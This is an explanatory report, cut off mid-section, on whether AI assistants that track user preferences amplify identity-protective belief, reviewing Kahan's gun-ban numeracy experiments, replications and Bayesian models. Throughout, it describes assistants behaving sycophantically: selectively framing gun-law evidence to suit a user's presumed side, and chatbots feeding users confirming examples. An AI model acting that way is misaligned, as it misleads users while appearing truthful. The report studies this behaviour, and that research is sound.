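# Will AI assistants that track user preferences amplify identity-protective belief?

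## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Identity-protective cognition is the habit of weighing evidence in ways that preserve the beliefs that mark a person as a member of a valued group. AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions in conversation. Companies train them partly on users' approval, and several assistants now store notes on who the user is. Such an assistant might strengthen the habit by giving each user evidence that favors the user's own side. It might also weaken the habit, because people can ask it awkward questions without friends or opponents watching.

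Suppose a man who owns several guns and belongs to a shooting club asks an assistant whether permitless carry, which lets adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit, lowers crime. The research does not give a clear answer. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public*, most earlier studies grouped permitless carry with looser permit systems, and they generally found that more permissive carry laws increase violent crime. A smaller group of studies looked at permitless carry more directly and found no effect or mixed effects, and some researchers thought it was too early to estimate the effect reliably. There are gaps across gun policy more broadly. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, ended a ten-year project with a report on 18 types of gun policy that drew on 207 studies, and the project's co-director still saw many areas without rigorous research.

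Now suppose the assistant's input includes the shooting club. It could tell him that the law lowers crime, which would be a plain error. It could also open with the null results, add that it may be too early to judge the effects, and mention the larger literature only in a clause at the end. A volunteer for a gun-control group might first read about the increase in violent crime and never learn that those studies mixed different laws together. Every sentence in these two selective answers could be true, but the two users would come away with opposite impressions and have little reason to suspect it.

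### How people bend evidence

The effect of permitless carry is a contested fact, meaning a question with a factual answer on which social or political groups disagree. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that a person's answer to one such question predicts their answers to others, and that these answers follow group lines. This is odd because the questions can be logically unrelated. Whether humans are heating the planet and whether concealed-carry laws raise crime, for example, depend on entirely separate bodies of evidence.

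One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion people want to reach, and not only accuracy, shapes how they handle evidence. People mostly do it without noticing. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that serves to keep beliefs marking membership in a valued group. The group need not be a political party. Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by ideology at all, and treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the ties that do matter to them, which for the gun owner might be his family and the club. He also argues that the habit can be rational for the individual, because one man's opinion on carry laws will not change the law but may well change how his friends treat him.

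A little arithmetic makes the definition exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

Say the gun owner puts the odds that permitless carry raises violent crime at 1 to 4, or 20%. He reads a study whose result is three times as probable if the law does raise violent crime as if it doesn't. His odds should move to 3 to 4, about 43%. If he decides that the researchers must be hacks, he has given the study a likelihood ratio of 1 and he stays at 20%. This is consistent with Bayes' theorem, which covers how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. His reasoning is identity-protective because he set the ratio by what believing the study would do to his place in the group.

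People who don't change sides after seeing new evidence may still have treated it fairly. In Kahan's hypothetical example, two people assign a climate study the same likelihood ratio of 3. One goes from 33% to 60% confidence and changes her mind, while the other goes from 1% to 3% and remains a firm sceptic, though she has treated the evidence just as fairly. Someone who had already read the study and taken it into account should not change her confidence at all.

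Confirmation bias and identity-protective reasoning produce similar behaviour. In confirmation bias, people weigh evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. In identity-protective reasoning, they weigh it by whether it fits their group's position. The two are hard to tell apart on an old issue, because group loyalty usually shaped people's existing beliefs too. They can be told apart on a new issue, where a person has no belief to confirm but may still sense which answer the group will favour.

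Desirability bias means giving more weight to evidence for what one hopes is true, whether or not a group is involved. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, distinguish it from confirmation bias using the example of a Donald Trump supporter who, before the 2016 US election, expected Hillary Clinton to win. A poll showing Clinton ahead matched his expectation but was bad news for him. Hope and identity can also conflict. If the gun owner's town has just introduced strict purchase permits and his daughter works nights at a petrol station there, he may badly want the permits to cut crime while everyone at the club insists that they cannot. He would then welcome evidence that the permits work, even though it would be awkward for him at the club. Tappin and colleagues observe that experiments often use group identity as a stand-in for desirability. A result about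 one may therefore not hold for the other.

### How an assistant comes to track what a user prefers

An assistant can come to fit its users through training on ratings, through a stored profile, or through inference from the conversation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate example answers. The model then writes answers to prompts, and OpenAI scores them with a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In one update, they included ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Preference training is the part of this process that adjusts a model towards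 answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly.

Ratings track the preferences of users as a group. The gun owner and the gun-control volunteer talk to the same trained model, and its training involved nothing specific to either of them. If the raters rewarded agreement, though, training could make the model tend to agree with whoever is asking.

A user profile is a stored summary of an individual user that the system places in the assistant's input before it answers. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, mostly recorded things on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the newer method, in which a background process reads across many past conversations and writes its own summary, including preferences that the user never framed as instructions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved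 memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Memory can also shape the search queries that ChatGPT sends to the web. The page's example is a restaurant search, but the same could in principle happen with a question about gun laws, and then the profile would affect which evidence the assistant finds as well as how it words the answer.

An assistant can infer things about a user without a stored record. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, use the term implicit personalization for when a model infers a user's background from nuances in the prompt and adjusts its answer to match. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, describe linguistic patterns as subtle as the choice of a few words, and *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*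 (2026) mentions Taylor Swift and Tesla as cultural references that are now politically charged. A user who asks about "constitutional carry", the supporters' name for permitless carry, has probably given the assistant a fair idea of where he stands.

All of this depends on identity cues, meaning information about who the user is, such as a party or a religion, rather than opinions the user has stated. In practice the two overlap, because a stated opinion can also indicate identity. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT opinions such as "I prioritize gun rights over gun control" and never named a party, so that the model would have to infer one. The routes also work in combination, since training can make a model inclined to please, while the profile and the conversation supply information about what would please this user.

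### When agreement is sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user where the evidence calls for correction or qualification. Researchers use the term in different ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, which is giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several others, from endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel to supporting political views the user already holds. Two studies of sycophancy may therefore have measured different things.

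The condition about evidence protects users who are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an arithmetic example. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement, even if the model adds a compliment. If the model answers 5, it disagrees with the user but is wrong. A test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would rate the wrong answer higher. Likewise, an assistant should agree with a user who says that the direct studies of permitless carry are mixed, whatever group the user belongs to.

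In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a grader first labels the user's claim, using separate labels for claims that are valid, refuted, contested among experts or grounded in values. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only if the model failed to challenge a claim that warranted correction. The separate label for values matters here because "permitless carry lowers crime" and "I have a right to carry" often appear in the same message, and only the first can be corrected with facts.

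Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, reach a similar conclusion with a three-condition test. The user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less well grounded, for instance by skipping a needed correction or dropping a relevant alternative. Warmth and politeness do not count as sycophancy, and neither does changing an answer in light of new evidence. If the gun owner cites a sound study that the assistant had left out, the assistant should shift its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as shifting further towards the user than the user's words justify as evidence, but leaves the exact boundary open.

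That is a real difficulty for contested facts, where graders may themselves disagree about the right answer. *Pander Score* (2026) offers a way round it. For one fixed claim, researchers vary how confident the user sounds, estimate the confidence *v* implied by each prompt and the confidence *c* expressed in each response, and fit a line:

c = α + βv.

The intercept α captures the model's usual position on the claim, and the slope β measures its deference to the user. A slope near zero means that the user's apparent stance makes almost no difference, and a negative slope means that the model's answers move away from that stance. β can be computed without knowing whether permitless carry lowers crime. However, it doesn't show which of the model's shifting answers was best, so a model that is consistently wrong scores as well as one that is consistently right.

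Perspective sycophancy, which means framing information through the user's worldview without openly agreeing with them, is harder to detect. The two slanted answers about permitless carry are examples. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish it from overt agreement and flattery, and reserve the term for excessive mirroring. They acknowledge that what counts as excessive is a value judgement. An answer that omits studies that challenge the user's view is excessive on any reasonable view. An answer that includes them all but explains them with examples familiar to a gun owner is much less clearly a fault, and might even be good teaching.

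### The chain, and the choice of comparison

The worry about assistants and identity combines four claims: people protect identity-linked beliefs, assistants shift their answers to suit users, those answers change beliefs, and users return to the assistants that agree with them. Each can be true or false without the others. If people weighed evidence on gun laws without regard to their groups, a slanted answer could still mislead them, as any bad source can. If assistants gave different users the same answer, users might still read it selectively, even without personalization. If slanted answers didn't change beliefs, the harm would be small. And if users did not come back for agreement, the effect would have less chance to build up. Returning users also leave more ratings and more conversations to summarise, which could lead assistants to shift their answers further.

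To estimate the share of users affected, we multiply the rates at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant slants its answer for one user in five and that a slanted answer shifts the beliefs of one reader in five. The assistant then affects only one user in twenty-five. That could still be a lot of people, but evidence about any single step is a poor guide to the size of the overall effect.

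In this report, an assistant amplifies identity-protective belief if it makes a user more overconfident in his group's belief, or makes him discount contrary evidence more heavily, than he would have been without it. Amplification does not include a user becoming justifiably more confident because the assistant showed him good evidence for his side that he had not seen. For whole groups, an assistant causes divergence if people who start on opposite sides end up further apart than they would have without it, and convergence if they end up closer together.

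The answer then depends on what "otherwise" means. The gun owner might start out 60% sure that permitless carry lowers crime. After a month, he might be at 65% with no assistant, 75% if he had searched the web and clicked on what he liked, 70% with a personalized assistant, and 50% with an impartial one. (These numbers are also invented.) The personalized assistant leaves him 5 points surer than he would be with no assistant, 5 points less sure than with web search, and 20 points surer than with the impartial assistant. Someone deciding whether people should use assistants at all needs the comparison with no assistant or with search, while a company deciding how to build one needs the comparison with an impartial assistant.

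An "impartial" assistant can mean different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares an agreeing assistant with a neutral one that lays out several perspectives, and only some of its studies add one that argues back. It uses the neutral assistant because being challenged may have effects of its own, so a difference between agreeing and arguing assistants could come from either the agreement or the challenge. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes an objective assistant, two sycophantic assistants of different strengths, and one that answers as it normally would, which is closest to what people use. ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chat, which ignores existing memories, could provide a narrower comparison because it removes the user's profile but leaves the effects of training in place.

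Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the question. In psychology experiments such as Kahan's, researchers can keep a piece of evidence the same, change what it means for the reader's group, and measure whether readers weigh it differently. Formal models show what would happen if users and assistants followed certain rules, but not whether they do. Studies of training can show whether raters favour agreement and whether a model learns to agree as a result. Researchers can also ask an assistant the same question under several user profiles and compare the answers, but this tests only the assistant, not its readers.

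The strongest evidence about effects on readers comes from experiments that randomly assign people to assistants. Experiments that instruct the assistant to agree show what agreement can do, but current products may have a much smaller effect, which has to be measured with an ordinary assistant. Records of real use cover far more people over far longer periods, and are the natural source for studying whether users come back. But people choose their own assistants and questions, so those who keep returning to an agreeable assistant may have been more set in their views from the start.

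## Experiments on how people treat evidence that threatens their group

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* reports the best-known experiment on identity-protective cognition. In the spring of 2013, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of numbers. They told some participants that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of cities that had banned concealed handguns. The arithmetic was the same in both cases. When the table was about the gun ban, people did worse if the right answer went against their political side's position, and this gap was widest among those who were best with numbers.

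The experiment became famous for its result about people who are good with numbers, but that result has mostly failed in later tests. The simpler result, that people read evidence more accurately when it suits their side, has held up fairly well. Researchers still disagree about whether motivation explains it.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and colleagues set out to test two competing explanations for why the public stays divided over facts that scientists have studied. According to the science comprehension thesis, people disagree because they misunderstand the evidence, so those with better reasoning skills should disagree less. According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, people use their reasoning skills to reach their group's position, so better skills could widen the gap.

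Each participant reported a party and an ideology, which the researchers combined into one scale. Each also took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers together with the habit of using them. The average score was 3.7. Participants then read one of four problems. In one of them, medical researchers had given a new cream to some patients with rashes and not to others, and had counted the results after two weeks:

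| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The question was whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

Patients who used the cream improved less often than those who did not. Of the 298 users, 223 improved (74.8%), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (83.6%). Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. One is to compare the users who got better with the users who got worse (223 against 75). The other is to compare the number of users and non-users who got better (223 against 107), ignoring that there were more users to begin with. Across all four problems, 59% of participants answered incorrectly, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

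A second skin-cream problem used the same numbers but swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. The two gun problems also used these numbers, this time as counts of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, divided by whether crime fell or rose. In one problem the data showed that bans increased crime, and in the other that they reduced it.

When the table was about a skin cream, more numerate people were more likely to read it correctly. About 48% of people in the top half of the numeracy scores did so, as did 75% of those in roughly the top tenth, and liberals and conservatives did about equally well. When the table was about a gun ban, only 57% of the top tenth read it correctly, and results depended heavily on people's politics. The researchers used a statistical model to predict that typical partisans who got three numeracy questions right would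 be 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the data favoured their side than if it went against them. For partisans who got seven right, the predicted gap was 45 points.

Most of the widening came from people whose side the data favoured. When the data showed that bans increased crime, a highly numerate conservative was 21 points more likely than a less numerate one to identify that result. When the data showed that bans reduced crime, a highly numerate liberal was 32 points more likely than a less numerate one to do so. When the right answer was unwelcome, the difference between more and less numerate people was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

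Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. Suppose the gun owner from the shooting club is good with numbers, and at a glance the table seems to show that bans cut crime. He doesn't like that result, so he does the division and finds that his first impression was wrong. If the headings are swapped, the table seems at a glance to show that bans raise crime, and he accepts that wrong answer without checking. A fellow member who is bad with numbers may dislike the first result just as much but be unable to find the flaw in it. The less numerate did worse than the highly numerate even when the right answer suited them, which suggests that people weren't simply ticking their side's answer without looking at the table.

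The result was uncertain from the start. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. The sample also included few highly numerate people. If about half of the top tenth saw a gun table, that is roughly 55 people, split across two parties and two versions of the problem, so the estimate for them depends heavily on the statistical model.

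Unexpectedly, the average participant was 26 points more likely to solve the gun problem when the data showed that bans increased crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to fail. This explanation relies on prior belief, not group loyalty. If prior belief can shift answers that much, it could also account for some of the gap between the parties.

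### Kahan's model and the test it calls for

In Kahan's model, group identity biases the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence. An observer sees only the resulting belief, which also depends on what the person believed before seeing the evidence.

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that the best test keeps the evidence the same and changes only how people think it bears on their group's position. If they then weigh the evidence differently, the group must have influenced them. In one such experiment, participants read about a fictional meteorologist, Robert Linden, who had a Harvard doctorate, a chair at MIT and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some were told he considered global warming a high risk, and others a low one. As Kahan describes it, people accepted or discounted him as an expert depending on whether he took their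 group's side.

In another experiment, people took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers told some of them that climate sceptics score higher on the test, and others that believers do. Participants then rated how well the test measures open-mindedness. They rated it higher when they had been told that their own side did better. The effect was similar on the left and the right, and stronger in people with higher scores. This separately supports the claim that better reasoners are more biased, although Kahan ran this study too.

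The bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. In another experiment of this type that Kahan describes, members of the public and law students interpreted ambiguous statutes in line with their cultural values, but practising lawyers and judges did not. Kahan attributes the difference to professional training, which he thinks gives people habits that resist the bias, at least within their own field.

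The design can also distinguish identity protection from confirmation bias. Suppose researchers persuade some free-market conservatives that accepting climate science is compatible with their group's attitude to markets. Their beliefs about the climate have not changed, so confirmation bias alone should not change how they treat a new climate study. Kahan expects a change, because accepting the study would now threaten their group identity less.

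### Attempts to repeat the gun-ban result

*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) listed four successful replications of the motivated numeracy effect, including one by Kahan and Peters with 1,596 people and one in Australia on climate change. But *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one success by an independent team (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results.

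Connor and colleagues' own study also failed to replicate the numeracy result. They recruited 746 people, mostly British with a few Dutch, and kept the numbers in the table the same but replaced the gun ban with a strict border policy meant to reduce radicalisation among immigrants. People's political outlook affected whether they read the table correctly, but there was no sign that this effect grew with numeracy.

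This is weaker evidence against Kahan than it may sound. The researchers planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money before reaching that number. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, which makes it hard to identify highly numerate people. Every participant spent ten minutes researching the topic online first, so there was no comparison group that only read the table.

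Persson and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered replication in 2021. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, it had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for the partisan gap to widen with numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues call the study mixed, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, list it among those that did not find the effect. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite it as showing that people are more accurate when the right answer suits their ideology. The last two descriptions are compatible because people can be more accurate on such answers without that advantage growing with numeracy.

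The most informative test so far is by Stagnaro and colleagues. Kahan and Peters had blamed failed replications on small samples of whoever was available online, so Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits Americans by random sampling. They checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. Their 2,355 participants, about twice as many as in the original study, each saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, filled with the numbers from the original study.

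People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether the result suited them or not. On gun control, Kahan's original topic, a result that suited people's politics raised accuracy by 19 points among those below the median in numeracy and by only 2 points among those above it, although this difference could be due to chance. Taxation was the only topic where the effect was larger among more numerate people, as Kahan had found, and that could also be due to chance.

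Later studies mostly agree. Gustafsson and colleagues asked 974 British residents whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns raised or lowered support for extremism. Participants' ideology affected their accuracy, and the size of this effect did not depend on their numeracy. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also reports a bias towards people's existing attitudes. It found no significant effect of numeracy on the size of that bias, but its data could not settle whether there is one.

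So the claim that better reasoners are more biased is poorly supported, at least for this task. The original finding was probably either a chance result or a large overestimate. Kahan also cites surveys in which the people who know the most science are the most divided over climate change. The division may well be real, but it could have causes other than biased reasoning. For example, people who follow an issue closely may have read more from their own side.

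The broader claim, that people favour congenial evidence, has much stronger support, though it doesn't hold everywhere. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Americans similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though the subjects were bitterly partisan. People therefore don't always misread data about politically divisive issues.

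### Whether prior beliefs could explain the pattern

Surprise could explain the selective effort that Kahan and colleagues describe just as well as a threat to the group. A gun owner knows what his club thinks about handgun bans, but he also has his own beliefs, from articles he has read and statistics he has heard. If a table seems to show that bans cut crime, he may check it because it surprises him, as anyone would check an unexpected thermometer reading. The errors would be the same, since people who check only surprising results will miss the mistakes in unsurprising ones.

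Stagnaro and colleagues credit Tappin, Pennycook and Rand with applying this point to the numeracy finding. People who reason well may rely more on what they already believe about an issue, rather than more on their group. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also question how strongly the numeracy effect, even if real, would support the identity-protection explanation.

Some participants may also get the table wrong without distorting anything to protect themselves. They are asked to report what one study shows, but someone who is 95% sure that bans don't work, and who knows that one study rarely settles anything, may instead report what they think is true.

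Trust in sources is another part of this explanation, and it applies to the experiment with the fictional meteorologist. Suppose that real experts are right about climate risk 90% of the time and that impostors are right half the time. (The numbers here are invented.) A woman is 90% sure that the risk is low, and from his credentials she puts the chance that Linden is a real expert at 80%. By her lights, a real expert would call the risk low with probability

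0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and would call it high with probability 0.18. An impostor would say either with probability 0.5. If Linden calls the risk low, Bayes' theorem raises her confidence in his expertise from 80% to about 87%. If he calls it high, her confidence falls to 59%. Someone who started out 90% sure of high risk would do the reverse. Both have applied the theorem correctly, and no group loyalty came into it.

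Their beliefs about the climate should still change, however. If Linden calls the risk high, the woman should trust him less but also raise her probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 34%. A person protecting an identity would dismiss him and stay at 10%. Researchers could distinguish these two people by measuring their views on the climate before and after they hear from Linden, but not by asking only whether he is an expert.

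The experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test has a similar problem. Few people have a prior opinion about that test, and Kahan's design holds constant what participants believe about the evidence itself, but their other beliefs can still affect how they weigh that evidence. For example, someone who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has some reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics do well.

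Direct attempts to separate identity from prior belief have produced conflicting results. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their beliefs about the topic and adjusted for the answers. The advantage from a politically congenial result fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, while a result that matched prior belief added another 6 points. This suggests that both identity and prior belief matter, but it isn't conclusive. A survey question measures belief imperfectly, so the measured effect of politics may include some of the effect of prior belief. Stagnaro and colleagues also found no sign that numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs.

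Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 American adults either the skin-cream or the gun-ban problem. Numeracy increased the bias when they sorted people by prior attitude to the issue, but not when they sorted them by political identity. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and registered their analysis only after looking at 429 responses. The study by Stagnaro and colleagues was larger and more representative, and it deserves more weight on the question of numeracy and priors.

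Gustafsson and colleagues' first experiment also produced an odd result. They measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism and compared people at the two ends. High scorers solved the skin-cream problem 68% of the time when the cream reduced rashes and 36% of the time when it made them worse. That 32-point gap is twice the gap the same group showed on prayer rooms, even though no one's standing with their friends depends on a skin cream. These participants may have expected a treatment to work, but then it is unclear why low scorers showed no such pattern. A difference in accuracy between two ideological groups therefore isn't proof that politics caused it.

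In the same experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues showed participants the problem a second time with a written explanation of how to do the division, which reduced the bias only slightly. In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, the researchers put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias shrank substantially. People seem to rely on belief or loyalty mostly when the numbers are hard to read. Clearer numbers should have made less difference if people were determined to reject the conclusion.

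### Hope, and payment for accuracy

Researchers can separate hope from prior belief more cleanly, because people often expect things they don't want. During the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay asked 900 Americans which candidate they wanted to win and which they thought would win, showed them evidence that one or the other was ahead, and then asked again who would win. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched their earlier forecast. There was little sign of a separate confirmation bias.

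This is a serious problem for the view that prior belief explains everything. A Trump supporter who expected Clinton to win gave extra weight to evidence that contradicted his expectation, because it was good news. The experiment is weaker evidence about identity, since most people who want a candidate to win also belong to the candidate's side. An election forecast also differs from a belief about gun laws, because everyone finds out within weeks who was right about the election, while a gun owner may never learn what permitless carry did to crime in his state.

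Some experiments pay people for correct answers to test whether they believe their partisan answers. When a survey asks a factual question with political overtones, some people may give the answer that flatters their party even if they don't believe it, and a reward for being right gives them a reason to stop. Several teams have reported that such rewards bring the answers of opposing partisans closer together. Kahan considers the study by Khanna and Sood the strongest of these because it used the gun-control table rather than quiz questions. In that study, highly numerate people were less prone to give politically biased answers when they were paid for being right.

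Bullock and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers and concluded that the gap between the parties' factual beliefs may be partly an illusion. Kahan argues instead that the unpaid answers are the realistic ones, because nobody outside the laboratory pays citizens for accurate beliefs about gun laws. In his view, payment shows how the same people think when they have a different goal. He also points out that both Bullock and colleagues and Khanna and Sood recruited on Mechanical Turk, where people earn pennies for small tasks and may guess which answer the researchers will pay for.

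Both sides are probably right about some people. A bias that shrinks when people are offered a small reward can't be a fixed inability to see the evidence. But it may still govern what they say and how they vote, since they get no such reward in ordinary political life.

### What each explanation predicts about an agreeable assistant

Suppose the gun owner pastes in the version of the table where the data show that bans reduce crime, and the assistant tells him what he would like to hear, that bans raise it. To give that answer, the assistant only has to stop after a first glance at the numbers, as he might have done himself.

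If the club member is protecting his identity, he will accept a welcome answer without checking it, but he would check an unwelcome one, perhaps by asking the assistant to look for flaws in the study. The assistant's agreement should then have the most effect on questions where his group has a position. If he learned that the club had changed its position on bans, the same answer should lose its appeal, even if his own beliefs about crime had not changed. An honest assistant would struggle to persuade him, because a correct reading of the table would not remove his social reasons for agreeing with his friends.

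The outlook is worse if the disputed claim about numeracy is true. An assistant can do the division for anyone, so people who are bad with numbers could now find the flaw in an unwelcome result as easily as people who are good with them. If people asked for this help only when a result displeased them, less numerate partisans would become as divided as Kahan's highly numerate ones. Stagnaro and colleagues' results suggest a milder outcome, in which help with the arithmetic makes both sides more accurate and leaves the gap between them about the same. Gustafsson and colleagues' second experiment suggests that the gap would shrink if the assistant showed everyone the two percentages without being asked.

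If prior beliefs and trust explain the gun owner's response, he treats the assistant as a source that is probably well informed. Its agreement makes him more confident, especially if he thinks it is reliable. The same should happen with a belief about a skin cream, or with anything else he already believes. If he learns that the assistant agrees with everybody, he should stop counting its agreement as evidence, whereas a man protecting his identity would have little reason to care. If the assistant disagrees with him, he should trust it somewhat less but still move towards its answer, as the woman in the climate example did.

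If people have a desirability bias, the assistant will influence them most when it tells them what they hope is true, which may not be what they already believe. The gun owner may have told the assistant that the town's new purchase permits won't cut crime, but hope for his daughter's sake that they will. In that case, repeating his opinion might hardly affect him, while telling him the permits were working could persuade him too easily.

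If many partisan answers are a show of loyalty, an agreeable assistant may change what people say more than what they believe. The effect should then be largest in casual political conversation and smaller when the user needs to be right. For example, a gun owner who asks whether a loaded pistol in the bedroom makes his family safer has a strong reason to want the truth, so he may be less inclined to welcome a flattering answer. But if he believed a wrong answer, it could harm him far more than a wrong answer about crime statistics would.

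## Formal models of a user who consults an agreeable assistant

Formal models show how an agreeable assistant can mislead a user who reasons perfectly and has no identity to protect. These models change only how the assistant chooses its evidence. If the user does have an identity to protect, hiding unwelcome evidence makes less difference the more the user already ignores it.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

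Suppose the gun owner thinks that permitless carry lowers crime and asks for studies. An impartial assistant would draw them from everything published, so the mix of findings would depend on what the law does. An agreeable assistant might instead give him the mix he would expect if he were right. In symbols, the agreeable assistant draws the evidence *d* from p(*d* | *h\**), where *h\** is the user's hypothesis, rather than from p(*d* | the true process).

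As an invented example, suppose a study favours his claim with probability 2/3 if the claim is true and 1/3 if it is false. A favourable study then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/2. The agreeable assistant chooses as if the claim were true, so a typical batch of twelve studies has eight in favour and four against. The four extra favourable studies multiply his odds by 2⁴, or 16, and raise his confidence in the claim from 60% to 96%. He would get the same batch if the claim were false, whereas an impartial assistant would then typically have given him four in favour and eight against, and his confidence would have dropped to about 9%.

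The argument does not depend on these numbers. When evidence comes from p(*d* | *h\**), each item changes the log odds of *h\** against a rival hypothesis *h* by an average of

Σ p(*d* | *h\**) log [p(*d* | *h\**) / p(*d* | *h*)],

summed over the possible items. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses predict exactly the same evidence. The user's confidence therefore tends to rise. But what he sees depends only on what he said, so it carries no information about the world, and he gets no closer to the truth.

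Researchers tested this argument with a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower guesses, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another set. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions:

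| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give sets from a random list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Give sets that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically (nothing about choosing sets) | 11.8% |
| Give sets that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12 from the chatbot that gave examples fitting people's guesses and 2-8-14 from the one that gave examples contradicting them. Both sets obey the true rule, so neither chatbot had to give a false example. Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the fitting chatbot and by 5.4 points with the ordinary one, yet more than nine in ten people in both groups ended up wrong. Confidence fell by 20.6 points with the contradicting chatbot and by 56.8 points with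 the random list.

The difference between the ordinary chatbot and the random list is large enough to take seriously. About 16% of the random-list group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose chatbot fitted their guesses, but these missing ratings are too few to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. The evidence that the ordinary chatbot did worse than the contradicting one is much weaker, and the difference only just passes a one-sided test.

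People did no worse with the chatbot that praised them than with the ordinary one, so flattery doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The ordinary chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. The game also can't show what identity would add, because people's friends don't care what they believe about even numbers. People come to a question about gun laws with firmer beliefs and other sources of information, which might make the effect smaller.

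### A conversation that feeds on itself

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of a hundred rounds, compared with three in the number game. The user's changing belief affects what she says and therefore what she hears next. In the paper's example, she starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation.

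Each round has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The bot then privately looks up two facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. It reports one item to her. Finally, she updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the bot picked one of its facts at random and reported it truthfully.

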